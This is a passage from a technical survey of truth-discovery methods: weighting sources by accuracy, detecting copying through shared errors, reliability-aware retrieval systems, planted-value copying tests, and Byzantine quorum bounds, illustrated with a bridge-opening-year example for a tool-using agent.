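| AccuFormat | AccuSim, allowing for rounding | 91.1 | 91.8 | 84.4 | 90.3 |
| AccuSimAttr | AccuSim, with an accuracy for each kind of fact | 92.9 | 95.0 | 83.3 | 95.2 |
| AccuFormatAttr | AccuFormat, with an accuracy for each kind of fact | 93.0 | 94.8 | 83.3 | 95.2 |
| AccuCopy | AccuFormat, with suspected copies discounted | 89.2 | 95.8 | 94.3 | 96.0 |

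When the methods had to estimate the sources' accuracies, five of the 15 beat the plain vote on stocks and four beat it on flights, but none beat it on both. When the accuracies were supplied, all 15 beat it on both. Weighting sources by accuracy therefore helped, and the main difficulty was finding the right weights. The comparison somewhat favors the supplied accuracies, because the researchers measured them on the same items they used for scoring. AccuCopy also received a list of known copiers.

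Copying reduced the accuracy of voting much more on flights than on stocks. Li, Dong and colleagues found five groups of flight websites, 16 in all, that shared their data. The two largest groups were only 71% and 53% accurate. Their shared errors often won the vote, which made the copiers look accurate and the websites with the true value look inaccurate. Keeping one website from each group raised the plain vote's accuracy from 86.4% to 92.7%. On stocks, the largest group had 11 websites but was 92% accurate, and removing its copies and those of a second, smaller group raised the vote's accuracy only from 90.8% to 92.3%. AccuCopy was the best method on flights but did worse than the vote on stocks, because it treated numbers very close to the true value as false and counted shared ones as evidence of copying.

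Adding more sources did not always help. When the researchers added websites in order of quality, most methods did best with the first five stock websites or the first nine flight websites and got worse as more were added. On stocks, the best method did no better than the best single website.

The premise of stable accuracy held for most sources. In each data set, the accuracy of about 60% of the websites had a standard deviation below five percentage points over a month. Four stock websites varied by more than ten points, the worst by 33. An agent that relies on a source's long record can still be misled by a sudden change. The stock website that had stopped updating was only 6% accurate by July, regardless of its earlier accuracy.

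A source may also be accurate on only one subject. Bloomberg scored 83% overall, lower than the other four leading financial websites, probably because it defined a few statistics, such as earnings per share, differently. A single overall accuracy would give its share prices too little weight and those statistics too much. Estimating a separate accuracy for each kind of fact raised AccuSim's score from 91.3% to 92.9% on stocks. On flights, it lowered the score slightly on the day in the table but raised the monthly average from 86.6% to 95.6%. But each estimate is then based on fewer items. An agent that needs 144 questions to measure a tool's accuracy on bridges needs another 144 for tunnels.

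The researchers also examined 40 errors by the best methods. Correct information about accuracy and copying would have fixed 21 of them, and four were more precise versions of the accepted answer. For the other 15, the claims contained no strong evidence for the accepted answer, so a better counting method would probably not have helped.

### The mirror-image solution

The equations for the three yes-or-no sources have a second solution. Accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 produce the same rates of agreement as 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Replacing every accuracy A with 1 − A, and every estimated answer with its opposite, leaves the observed claims just as probable. In the second solution, the best source becomes the worst. Collecting more claims does not reveal which solution is correct.

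Most methods choose between the two by starting from something close to a majority vote, which works if most sources are better than chance. If most tools instead repeat popular misconceptions about which bridges are the longest in their countries, the procedure gives those tools high weights and gives the lowest weight to the one that looked up the actual lengths.

The danger is smaller when there are many possible answers and sources make independent errors. If there are m equally likely false values, replacing every source's accuracy A with its mirror image, 2/(m + 1) − A, would produce the same rates of agreement between pairs. With ten false years, the mirror image is negative for any accuracy above 0.18, so reasonably accurate sources don't have one. Inaccurate sources can be detected because their errors scatter and they rarely agree with each other, but this no longer holds when they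 share the same false values.

Language model agents built on the same base model tend to make the same mistakes. In *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, Berti-Equille (2026) studied 13 AI agents answering questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The classical methods favored the group of agents that agreed with each other, and ranked the agents in the reverse order of their true accuracy. Berti-Equille added weights to a one-coin Dawid-Skene model so that agents with the same base model together counted as roughly one vote. On 10,000 questions, this version got 71.6% right, compared with 67.4% for a majority vote, and ranked the agents in order of their true accuracy.

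Across 2,852 smaller groups of agents on four tests, the correction improved the answers when the largest cluster of similar agents was weaker than the others and made them worse when that cluster was the strongest. Berti-Equille found no statistic that distinguishes the two cases without some known answers. One may still exist, but until someone finds it, an agent whose tools share a base model needs some questions with known answers to judge whether the correction will help.

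### When the agent has no record to learn from

An agent that asks five unfamiliar tools a single question has almost no data for estimating their accuracy, which is known as the cold-start problem. Iterating makes it worse by creating false certainty. Suppose the agent starts by giving all five tools an accuracy of 0.8 and applies the Bayesian vote with m = 10. The first round gives 1932 a probability of 0.975. The estimated accuracy of T1 to T3 then becomes 0.975 and that of T4 and T5 becomes 0.024, because each tool has made only this one claim. The second round gives 1932 a probability above 0.999999, even though the agent still has no evidence beyond the three-to-two vote.

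The simplest remedy is for the agent to estimate each source's accuracy from past questions, store the estimates, and use them as fixed weights for new questions, which also saves time. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) observes that truth discovery revises all its estimates together, whereas a memory shared by several agents must accept or reject each new claim immediately. Its system keeps a separate trust score for each domain and ignores models' stated confidence. A stored record doesn't help with a source the agent has never used.

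For a new source, the agent can start with an outside rating, such as the publisher's reputation, and revise it as evidence arrives. It might count a rating of 0.8 as ten past answers, eight of them right. If the source then gets 12 of 20 questions right, its estimated accuracy is (8 + 12)/(10 + 20) = 0.67. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, object that reputation may not match actual reliability and that many sources have no clear reputation. Revising the rating addresses the first objection, but the agent still lacks a starting rating for sources with no clear reputation.

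The agent could estimate each tool's accuracy by asking it about 20 bridges whose opening years the agent has already confirmed. If T4 gets 18 right, its estimated accuracy is 0.9, with a 95% interval from about 0.70 to 0.97. The choice between 1931 and 1932 depends on whether T4's accuracy is above 0.853, so this interval is too wide to settle it. But the interval easily rules out a mirror-image accuracy of 0.1. These checks are much weaker evidence about a source that answers them honestly but lies on other questions.

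### Retrieval systems that estimate reliability

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using documents found by a search. Standard RAG systems rank documents by relevance to the question, so a false page can rank highly if it matches the question well. Several newer systems also estimate how far to trust each source or document.

RA-RAG, which Hwang and colleagues introduced in 2024, stores a track record for each source. For each of a set of questions, a language model answers from one source's documents at a time or replies that it does not know. A filter removes answers that the documents do not support, and answers with the same meaning count as one. RA-RAG then runs a weighted vote, starting with equal weights. A source's reliability w is the share of its answers that match the winning answers, leaving out the questions it could not answer. Its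 new weight is Nw − 1, where N is the number of sources, and RA-RAG alternates between voting and updating the weights until both stop changing. For a new question, it takes a weighted vote among the four most reliable sources that have relevant information. In the bridge example, with the accuracies used earlier, 1931 scores 7 and 1932 scores 4, because RA-RAG stops at four sources and so counts only two of the three that gave 1932.

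Hwang and colleagues tested RA-RAG on simulated sources, using 200 questions to estimate reliability and 1,400 to test the answers. In one experiment, between one and seven of nine sources were adversaries that gave true information only 10% of the time, while the rest were 90% reliable. Majority voting's performance fell sharply with more than four adversaries, while RA-RAG's fell much less. These adversaries were easier to detect than real ones might be, because they gave false answers to the 200 estimation questions too. If seven adversaries had agreed on their false answers, they would have won the first vote and received the highest weights.

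In a test on real sources, RA-RAG used Google News results to check claims by two politicians and a social media account that posts breaking news.

| Source | Claims | Estimated reliability | Share of claims actually true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 388 | 0.175 | 0.165 |
| Politician B | 104 | 0.539 | 0.606 |
| Social media account | 244 | 0.660 | 0.738 |

The estimates put the three in the right order, although two were about seven points too low. Public figures' claims attract many fact-checks, but Hwang and colleagues expect the method to struggle on specialised topics that few other sources cover. An obscure bridge would be such a case. RA-RAG also estimates reliability in advance, so it could keep trusting an account after someone hacked it.

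In *MultiRAG*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a system that updates its sources' track records as it works. A source's record is a running average of its past credibility and the probabilities of its accepted answers to the current query. If a source has a record of 0.9 over 50 items, and its next ten items contribute a total probability of 4, its record falls to (50 × 0.9 + 4)/60 = 0.82. MultiRAG combines the source's record with a language model's assessment of the claim and a measure of how well the claim agrees with other claims, and discards claims that score too low.

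Wu and colleagues ran 100 queries on each of four data sets and measured F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of returned answers that are correct with the share of correct answers returned. MultiRAG scored 78.6 on stocks, against 68.0 for ChatKBQA, a system that answers questions from structured databases. On books, it scored 66.8 against 59.1. On films and flights, it was only about a point ahead. Removing the scoring of individual claims lowered F1 by 13 to 14 points on every data set. Since that step combines agreement, the model's assessment and the track record, the test does not show how much the track record contributed.

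Li and Chen (2026), in *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, extend a limited number of trusted checks to a whole collection of documents. Their system, TrustPropRAG, links documents that support or contradict each other, along with documents from the same source. It then gives each document i a trust score τᵢ between 0 and 1 by minimising the sum of three kinds of penalty:

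- (τᵢ − τⱼ)² for two documents that support each other or share a source, so that their scores stay close
- (τᵢ + τⱼ − 1)² for two that contradict each other, so that both cannot score highly
- (τᵢ − yᵢ)² for a document on which users have given feedback, where yᵢ is close to 1 if they found it reliable and close to 0 if they did not.

The system weights the penalty for each link by how certain it is of that link. Replacing every score τ with 1 − τ leaves these penalties unchanged, so the links alone don't determine which side to trust. Only the feedback does, and its influence spreads along the links to documents that nobody has rated.

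Li and Chen tested TrustPropRAG on three sets of 300 questions and added invented documents with false answers for half of the questions. With feedback on 30% of the documents, TrustPropRAG gave the correct answer 3 to 11 percentage points more often than the best of five other systems. A further test on two of the sets separated the effect of spreading the feedback from the effect of having it.

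| System | Correct answers | Factual documents among the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RAG | 31% | 51% |
| Feedback used but not spread | 36% | 62% |
| Feedback spread through support and contradiction only | 44% | 79% |
| Full TrustPropRAG | 49% | 92% |

The third row is the best guide to real performance. These two sets had no information about sources, so the researchers invented it by putting factual documents in some groups and false documents in others. As a result, the links given to the full system never connected a true document to a false one. The feedback was also simulated, but even when 40% of the ratings were wrong, the system did better than it did without feedback.

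Other recent systems do not estimate the accuracy of sources. *ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) breaks documents into individual facts and has a language model rate the credibility of each one. This can catch one false statement in an otherwise good document, but the model may have no way to judge a fact that was not in its training data, such as the opening year of a small bridge.

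*EVIDENTIALRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) describes a system that converts disagreement between passages into a measure of uncertainty. Suppose one passage supports 1932 with a strength of 0.8 and leaves 0.2 undecided, and another does the same for 1931. The conflict between them is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If the system adds all of this to the 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 that neither passage decides, the combined uncertainty is 0.68, and each year keeps 0.16. Depending on the uncertainty, the system answers directly, explains the disagreement or abstains. On ambiguous questions from the CRAG benchmark, it gave unsupported or false answers 34.8% of the time, compared with 45.3% for an earlier system that tries to correct poor search results. The approach needs no estimate of any source's accuracy, so an agent with one question and no track records could use it.

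## Detecting sources that copy from one another

If T2 and T3 took the year 1932 from T1, a vote weighted by accuracy counts one claim three times. The agent therefore needs to know which sources copy, but websites rarely cite the source of a fact.

Dong and colleagues proposed in 2009 that shared mistakes are evidence of copying. A bridge has one true opening year and many possible false ones, so independent sources seldom give the same false year. If T1 and T2 both give 1887 for a bridge that opened in 1902, and also share false years for two other bridges, one probably copied from the other, or both copied from a third source.

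### The probability of copying

The calculation compares two explanations for the claims of a pair of sources. Either the sources are independent, or one copies each claim from the other with probability c (the copying rate) and otherwise answers independently. Both sources have accuracy A, and each data item has m equally likely false values. The table uses A = 0.8, c = 0.8 and m = 10.

| Outcome for one data item | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies | Ratio |
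|---|---|---|---|
| Same true value | A² = 0.64 | cA + (1 − c)A² = 0.768 | 1.2 |
| Same false value | (1 − A)²/m = 0.004 | c(1 − A) + (1 − c)(1 − A)²/m = 0.161 | 40.2 |
| Different values | The remaining 0.356 | (1 − c) × 0.356 = 0.071 | 0.2 |

The ratio is the factor by which each outcome multiplies the odds of copying. One shared false value is as strong as about 20 shared true ones, and it takes between two and three disagreements to cancel it. If a pair shares x true values and y false ones and disagrees on z items, and α is the probability of copying before anyone looks at the claims, then

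odds of copying = α/(1 − α) × (1 − c + c/A)^x × (1 − c + cm/(1 − A))^y × (1 − c)^z.

Suppose T1 and T2 have dated the same 20 bridges, and α is 0.2, the value Dong and colleagues used. If T1 and T2 give the same true year for 14 bridges, the same false year for three, and different years for the other three, the odds of copying are almost 1,700 to 1. If they give the same true year for 17 bridges and different years for three, the odds are about 1 to 23. T1 and T2 agree on 17 bridges in both cases, so a simple count of agreements could not tell them apart.

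This evidence is scarce when the copier has chosen an accurate original, as Li and colleagues note in their survey of truth discovery. If both sources have an accuracy of 0.99, one shared true year multiplies the odds of copying by only 1.008, and 50 multiply them by about 1.5. Undetected copying does no harm while the original is right, but when the original is wrong, the copies add votes for its mistake.

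### Discounting a copied vote

A copier should keep part of its vote, because it may have looked up some of its values for itself. Dong and colleagues take the sources of a value one at a time. Each source's vote counts in proportion to the probability that it did not copy the value from any source already counted:

I(S) = the product of (1 − c × P) over the sources already counted,

where P is the probability that S and the earlier source are dependent.

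If T2 and T3 certainly copy T1 and the copying rate is 0.8, T1 has a full vote and T2 has 0.2 of a vote. T3 shares errors with both T1 and T2, so the formula discounts it twice, to 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The three votes for 1932 therefore add up to 1.24. With an accuracy of 0.6, each full vote has a weight of 2.71, so the score for 1932 falls from 8.12 to 3.36, compared with 9.00 for 1931. The probability of 1931 rises from 0.705 to 0.995.

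Discounting T3 twice is slightly too harsh if T3 copied only from T1. A strict count would then give 1.4 votes and a score of 3.79, still well below the score for 1931. 1931 would also still win if T5 copied T4, though its score would drop to 5.40 and its probability would be 0.85.

When copying is only probable, computing an exact vote count means considering every possible pattern of who copied whom, and the number of patterns grows exponentially. In an example by Dong and colleagues, three sources give the same value and each pair has a 0.4 probability of dependence. The exact count is 2.08 votes. Taking the sources one at a time gives 1 + 0.68 + 0.46 = 2.14, and they prove that this shortcut never exceeds the exact count by more than 50%.

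### Which source is the copier

The formula for the odds is symmetrical, so it gives the same result whether T2 copied T1 or T1 copied T2. The direction matters when the two have different accuracies, because the original should keep its full weight. If a source with a weight of 4.50 copied from one with a weight of 2.71, together they should count for 2.71 + 0.2 × 4.50 = 3.61. If the source with a weight of 2.71 was the copier, they should count for 4.50 + 0.2 × 2.71 = 5.04.

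Dong and colleagues use accuracy to infer which source copied the other. Copied claims are as accurate as the source they came from, so the source whose other claims are much more or less accurate than the shared ones is probably the copier. Suppose T1 has an accuracy of 0.6 and T2 has an accuracy of 0.9. With the same copying rate and number of false values as before, each false value they share makes it about four times as likely that T2 copied T1 as the reverse, while each true value they share favours T1 as the copier by 1.4 to 1. If six of ten shared values are true, the odds are about 32 to 1 that T2 is the copier. If nine are true, the odds are between 5 and 6 to 1 that T1 is.

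This clue disappears when the accuracies are similar, and it can be unreliable even when they differ. *Global Detection of Complex Copying Relationships Between Sources*, a follow-up by Dong, Berti-Equille and colleagues, tested the 2009 method on simulated chains of copiers. The method found every case of direct copying but got only 18% of the directions right.

The newer method also considers which items a source covers and how it formats them. In one example, a bookshop lists one author as "Loshin, Peter" and another as "Jonathan Lazar". Two other shops each use one of these formats. The shop with mixed formats probably copied one entry from each of them, since a shop that typed its own entries would tend to follow one style. Using such clues, the method found about three quarters of the direct copying in the chains and got its direction right.

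### The table of five sources

The example of five researchers' employers shows how copying, accuracy and truth depend on each other. Sources 4 and 5 copied from Source 3. False values are in italics.

| Source | Stonebraker | Dewitt | Bernstein | Carey | Halevy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | MIT | MSR | MSR | UCI | Google |
| Source 2 | *Berkeley* | MSR | MSR | *AT&T* | Google |
| Source 3 | MIT | *UWisc* | MSR | *BEA* | *UW* |
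| Source 4 | MIT | *UWisc* | MSR | *BEA* | *UW* |
| Source 5 | *MS* | *UWisc* | MSR | *BEA* | *UW* |

Taking a plain vote first and then looking for copiers among the sources that share false values can identify the wrong sources. Here, UWisc, BEA and UW win the vote, so Sources 3 and 4, the copiers, appear to be right about everyone. With the factors from the bridge calculation, their five supposedly true agreements put the probability of copying at only 0.38. Sources 1 and 2, which don't copy, appear to share two false values, MSR for Dewitt and Google for Halevy, and their probability of copying comes out at 0.95.

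Dong and colleagues therefore estimate copying before the first vote, allowing for each shared value to be either true or false. The pairs among Sources 3, 4 and 5 initially have a probability of dependence of 0.99, and Sources 1 and 2 have 0.87 because they agree on three of the five researchers. The copied values then get 1.24 votes. Google gets 1.3 and wins narrowly, as does MSR for Dewitt. Once those values are accepted as true, Sources 1 and 2 share no errors. In the second round, their probability of dependence falls to 0.18 and Google's count rises to 1.85.

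Only Carey's employer is still wrong, because UCI has one vote against 1.24 for BEA. The full method corrects this by taking the accuracy of each source into account. Every round re-estimates the copying, the score of each value and the accuracy of each source. The true values are UCI and Google.

| Round | UCI | BEA | Google | UW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.61 | 2.00 | 2.10 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.68 | 2.12 | 2.74 | 2.12 |
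| 3 | 2.12 | 2.24 | 3.59 | 2.24 |
| 4 | 2.51 | 2.14 | 4.01 | 2.14 |
| 11 | 4.73 | 1.47 | 6.67 | 1.47 |

Source 1 gains weight from its correct claims about researchers, and by the fourth round this weight is enough for UCI to overtake BEA. The direction of copying stays uncertain to the end because Sources 3 and 4 make identical claims, and no calculation on those claims can show which source came first. The full method may also never converge. A change in the selected values can reverse the apparent direction of copying, which can change the values back, so the procedure stops when it starts to oscillate.

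The example depends on Source 2, whose agreement with Source 1 gave Google its narrow lead. When the copies are a large majority, the circularity can make the method fail. Berti-Equille, a co-author of the 2009 paper, tested this in 2026 by taking a pool of real agents and adding invented ones that all gave the same wrong answer. With weights based on shared errors, judged against the current estimate of the truth, about 46% of answers were correct. The figure was about 72% with weights based on how often agents agreed, right or wrong, and about 86% with weights based on knowing which agents had the same origin.

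Treating every agreement as suspicious can make a method less accurate than a plain majority vote. Berti-Equille also added ten slightly altered copies of the best agent. Majority voting rose from 61% to 81% correct because the copies were mostly right, while the method that discounted them stayed at 71 to 72%.

### Bookstores and simulated copiers

Dong and colleagues tested their method on author lists from 877 online bookstores that sold through AbeBooks. The data covered 1,263 computer science books, with an average of 19 listings and four different author lists per book. They checked the results for 100 randomly chosen books against the author lists on the covers. Precision is the share of these books for which a method picked the right list, with the authors in the right order.

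| Method | Precision | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain voting | 0.71 | 0.2 |
| Accuracy only | 0.79 | 1.1 |
| Copying only | 0.83 | 28.3 |
| Accuracy and copying | 0.87 | 185.8 |
| Accuracy, copying and similar values | 0.89 | 197.5 |

With 100 books, the gap between 0.79 and 0.87 is eight books, which is weak evidence by itself, but a larger comparison supports it. Across all the books, plain voting and the method that uses both accuracy and copying disagreed on 143. The researchers looked up each book's authors and found that the full method was right on 119 and plain voting on 15.

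It is less clear that the method found real copiers, because nobody knew which stores copied and the experiment could only test the author lists. The most common error in the plain vote was a missing author, and two stores that each list only a book's first author will agree on a false value without any copying. Discounting such stores still improves the answers. A vote among the ten stores that others seemed to copy most had a precision of only 0.58, so those stores were not authorities either.

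One simulation, in which it was known who copied whom, had ten independent sources and nine copiers that each took 80% of their values from the same original. Plain voting did badly, while the method that considered copying did about as well as if the copiers had not been there. The exception was when sources were wrong 90% of the time and none was authoritative. The independent sources then agreed so seldom that the copied values stayed slightly ahead, which made the copiers look accurate, and their values came to dominate the results.

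A second set-up had 25 to 100 sources, four in five of them copiers. Weighting by accuracy without looking for copiers did worse there than plain voting. As with the flight websites, copiers that win a vote look accurate and so gain weight in the next round. Weighting by accuracy alone did improve the results for the bookstores, but an agent can't tell in advance which case it is in, so adding accuracy weights without checking for copying is risky.

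### Chains and hidden origins

If T3 copied T2 and T2 copied T1, all three pairs share errors, and a method that looks at one pair at a time will wrongly conclude that T3 also copied T1 directly. It will also wrongly find copying between two sources that both copied a third. The follow-up paper corrects for this by measuring how much accepting one case of copying lowers the probability of the others. Suppose a source seems to have copied A, B and C. If accepting that it copied C lowers the probabilities that it copied A and B by 0.8 each, while accepting that it copied either A or B lowers the probability that it copied C by only 0.5, the corrected method keeps C and drops A and B.

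On the bookstore data, this reduced 1,553 pairs with apparent copying to 465 with direct copying. The remaining chains were up to nine steps long.

The researchers tested the method on 18 weather websites, where partner lists and source code revealed some of the real connections. They counted 14 cases of copying. When it examined one pair of sites at a time, the improved method found 12 of these cases but reported 26 false ones. After the correction, it found 11 and reported three false ones. The test somewhat favors the method, because the researchers had inferred nine of the 14 cases partly from large overlaps in the data, which the method also uses as evidence.

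Two of the origins, Weather.com and a data supplier called WDT, were outside the data set. When an origin is missing from the data set, the method can only report that the sites using it copy from each other. Commercial data sources often share a supplier. In Li and colleagues' deep-web study, the 11 stock websites that shared their data all took it from one company, Financial Content.

Mistakes about which source copied from which do little harm when the agent is choosing a value. If the common origin of T1, T2 and T3 is hidden, the method treats one of them as the original and discounts the others, so the origin still gets about one vote. When Dong and colleagues added chains and hidden origins to their second simulation, the precision of the full method did not change. These mistakes matter more when the agent wants another opinion, because it should avoid any source that copies, directly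 or indirectly, from one it has already asked.

### Thousands of sources

The basic method compares every pair of sources on every item they share, and repeats this in every round. Five tools make only ten pairs, which are easy to compare, but an agent that keeps records on websites may have thousands of sources. In *Scaling up Copy Detection*, Li, Dong and colleagues used a data set with 3,182 bookstores, or about five million pairs, and the basic method took more than three hours (11,536 seconds).

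Their faster method builds an index with one entry for each value that at least two sources share. The method starts with the values most likely to be false, since those are the strongest evidence of copying, and never examines pairs of sources that share nothing or only a few values that are probably true. This cut the time to 47.7 seconds, and on two smaller data sets it gave the same results as the basic method. The researchers then made the method stop examining a pair once the evidence was decisive and, in later rounds, update only what had changed. This cut the time to 7.9 seconds but changed the results slightly.

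Sampling the data items cut the time further, to 3.8 seconds, but sampling can remove evidence of copying. In a smaller set of 894 stores, a random tenth of the items revealed only 17% of the copying pairs found with the full data, because many stores list just a few books. Keeping at least four items per store raised this to 84% but required about half of all the items. Sampling had much less effect on the choice of author lists, which was right for 89% of the checked books with the full data and 87% with the random tenth.

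### Planting a false value

These methods all rely on mistakes that sources happen to make. Someone who controls a source can instead plant a false value in it and check whether other sources repeat it. An invented value has almost no chance of appearing elsewhere independently, so a single match is very strong evidence of copying and also shows which source copied the other.

In December 2010, Google planted false search results to test whether Microsoft's search engine, Bing, was copying from it. According to Search Engine Land's *Google*, an article based on the company's account, Google had noticed that Bing returned the right page for rare misspellings without correcting the spelling. Google's engineers made up about 100 search terms that almost nobody would type and forced an unrelated page to the top of its results for each. For instance, a search for "hiybbprqag" led to a page about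 seating at a Los Angeles theatre. Starting on 17 December, about 20 engineers ran the searches at home in Microsoft's browser, with the Bing toolbar on, and clicked on the planted pages. By 31 December, some of the planted results had appeared on Bing.

CBS News' *Hiybbprqag?* quotes Google's comparison of the planted results to marked bills in a bank. Microsoft did not deny using the data. Time's *Search Engine Fight* (2011) reports that Microsoft called the test a "spy-novelesque stunt" and described customer data, which users had agreed to share, as one of many inputs to its rankings.

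Only seven to nine of the 100 planted results appeared, and Google could not explain why the others did not. The test therefore showed that Bing learnt from clicks on Google, but it did not measure how much. The Google engineer Matt Cutts conceded this limit in *My thoughts on this week's debate*, writing that Google suspected the practice for many kinds of queries and chose rare ones because they were the easiest to test. For common queries, Bing had plenty of other information, so Google's influence may have been small.

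The low rate also means that a negative result is weak evidence that a source isn't copying. If a copier picks up 8% of planted values, someone who plants ten has a 43% chance of seeing none of them copied. Planting 36 gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

A more recent test traced copying through an intermediary. In a lawsuit against the AI search company Perplexity, Reddit (2025) says it used "the digital equivalent of marked bills" to show that Perplexity was using Reddit content scraped from Google's results. The Decoder describes the marked bill as a test post that only Google's search engine could crawl. Its content appeared in Perplexity's results within hours. This is one side's account in a legal dispute, but the test was well designed, because the post's appearance in those results identified the route through Google as well as the copying.

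An agent's operator could do the same with a database it runs, by adding an invented bridge with an invented opening year and then querying the other tools about it. Inventing a bridge is better than giving a real one a false year, which could mislead people. The test detects copying only from sources the operator can edit, so it could not show whether T2 and T3 copy from a T1 that someone else runs.

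### Popular misconceptions

The factor of 40 assumes that all false values are equally likely, which is often untrue. Suppose 70% of the sources that get a bridge's year wrong give the one on its misleading plaque, and the rest are spread evenly over nine other years. Sharing the plaque's year then multiplies the odds of copying by only about 6, while sharing one of the rare years multiplies them by 120. An agent that uses 40 for both will mistake independent sources that relied on the plaque for copiers.

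Dong and colleagues offer two corrections. One replaces 1/m with the average chance that two wrong answers match. Here that raises the value from 0.1 to about 0.5 and lowers the factor for any shared false value to about 8. The other uses the current probability that a value is true. A popular false value tends to have a high probability, so sharing it counts as weak evidence of copying. Either correction protects independent sources from being mistaken for copiers, but the misconception then keeps all its votes, because a test for copying can't remove an error that each source made independently.

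Language models share many errors of this kind. Berti-Equille also ran both of the 2009 methods on the answers of the 13 AI agents.

| Questions | Majority vote | Copying only | Accuracy and copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 62.4% | 57.0% | 53.0% |
| TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions) | 65.0% | 55.6% | 56.2% |

The sets had only 160 and 100 questions, and none of these gaps is statistically significant. Still, the methods showed no advantage in a setting with many shared errors.

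### Paraphrase and selective copying

Plagiarism detectors look for long runs of identical words. A language model that rewrites a page leaves few such runs, but it usually keeps specific values, such as the date 1932. Comparing values therefore still works on paraphrased text, provided that the agent extracts them correctly. Li and colleagues observe that this method also suits databases, whose entries have no natural order and so may share no long passages even after copying.

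Rewriting by a model removes the clues to which source copied from the other, because the model puts every name and date into one format. The model may also correct some of the errors it recognises. If it corrects errors about famous bridges but not obscure ones, the errors left in the copy are the ones the agent is least likely to recognise.

Selective copying is harder to detect because the formula needs a copying rate, and a wrong rate can reverse the result. Suppose T1 and T2 each have an accuracy of 0.8, and T2 copied 20 of its 100 answers from T1. A typical result would be 67 shared true values, four shared false values and 29 disagreements. With an assumed copying rate of 0.8, the 29 disagreements outweigh everything else, and the probability of copying is less than one in a billion. With an assumed rate of 0.2, the same claims give a probability of 0.99. In the 2009 simulations, a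 badly chosen rate also lowered precision sharply, but re-estimating it in every round mostly solved the problem. Using a single rate for all pairs will still miss a source that copies much less than the others, so the follow-up paper estimates a separate rate for each pair and direction.

The follow-up also uses the pattern of agreement. In one example, two sources describe the same five books with four facts each, and agree on 12 of the 20 facts. Scattered agreements suggest coincidence, but if the sources agree on every fact about three books and on none about the other two, one of them probably copied three whole entries. A method that treats each fact separately gives odds of 0.07 to 1 in both cases, before allowing for α. Allowing for the copying of whole entries raises the figure to 1.37 for the scattered agreements and to 188 for the concentrated ones. An agent that records only the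 opening year of each bridge cannot detect these patterns, so it should also keep the length, the designer and whatever else its tools return.

### Sources with one or two items in common

Most pairs of sources overlap very little. Of the 385,000 pairs of bookstores, only 2,916 had ten or more books in common. When two sources share only one or two items, the agent seldom knows whether the shared value is false, and the strength of the evidence for copying depends heavily on that. Li and colleagues average over both possibilities. With an accuracy of 0.8, a copying rate of 0.8 and ten false values, the factors are as follows.

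| Probability that the shared value is true | Factor for the odds of copying |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.01 | 16 |
| 0 | 40 |

A shared value that is as likely to be true as false is hardly better evidence of copying than a shared true value. The factor reaches 10 only when the agent is nearly certain that the value is false, and then the agent doesn't need to count votes on that item.

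For the bridge alone, the Bayesian vote gave 1932 a probability of 0.294. Given that probability and an accuracy of 0.6 for T1 and T2, their agreement on 1932 multiplies the odds of copying by 3.3. This raises a starting probability of copying of 0.05 to 0.15, 0.2 to 0.45, and 0.5 to 0.77. Dong and colleagues had 100 items per source and could vary the starting value from 0.1 to 0.9 without changing the precision of their results. With one item, the starting value largely determines the result, so the agent has to estimate copying from the sources' answers about other bridges first.

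## Byzantine faults and quorum sizes

The methods so far treat a source's errors as chance events whose probability the agent can estimate. Such an estimate is of little use for a source that can lie arbitrarily, because the source may answer 20 test questions correctly and lie on the next. Byzantine fault tolerance replaces the estimates with one assumption, that at most f of the n sources are faulty. The aim is to find how large n must be for the agent to reach the right answer whatever the faulty sources do.

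The bound depends on the situation and ranges from f + 1 to 5f. Every bound assumes that an attacker can't add sources at will and that non-faulty sources give the true value.

### One agent that hears from every source

Suppose one agent asks n sources when a bridge opened, and all of them reply, but f of them are faulty. The faulty sources do the most damage by agreeing on one false year, which then gets f votes. The true year gets the other n − f votes and wins if n − f > f, so n must be at least 2f + 1.

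No rule for combining replies can guarantee a correct answer with fewer than 2f + 1 sources when f of them may be faulty. Suppose the agent has only two sources, one of which may be faulty, and T1 gives 1932 while T4 gives 1931. The agent would receive these replies whether the bridge opened in 1932 and T4 was faulty, or it opened in 1931 and T1 was faulty. Any rule gives the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one of them. The same argument applies to any 2f sources that split evenly.

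Schneider's *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* gives the same bound for a service that runs on several computers and takes the majority output. An agent can accept any value that f + 1 sources give, because at least one of them must be working correctly. If at most two of the five tools are faulty, the three votes for 1932 are enough to accept that date.

### Missing replies

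If T5 does not reply, the agent may not know whether the tool is faulty or slow. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) derives a higher bound from this uncertainty. Its system runs a service on n replicas, which are copies of the same program on different computers. The system must be able to proceed after n − f replies, since f faulty replicas may never answer. But the missing replies might belong to slow, honest replicas, and then f of the replies that arrived could be false. That leaves n − 2f honest replies, which outnumber the false ones only if n − 2f > f. The system therefore needs at least 3f + 1 replicas.

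An agent can also count the two problems separately. If up to b sources lie and up to s honest sources fail to reply, at least n − b − s honest replies arrive, and these must outnumber b false ones. This gives

n ≥ 2b + s + 1.

Setting both b and s to f gives 3f + 1 again. An agent that expects at most one lie and one missing honest reply needs four tools. If up to three honest replies could be missing, it needs six.

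The agent needs the extra sources only if it must decide before every honest tool has replied. If it can wait or repeat its calls until they all have, it needs only 2f + 1 sources. It stops when f + 1 tools give the same year, because the honest tools will eventually reach that number and the faulty tools can't reach it on their own. A deadline that honest tools always meet also works, because any tool that misses it must be faulty.

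### Claims the agent can check

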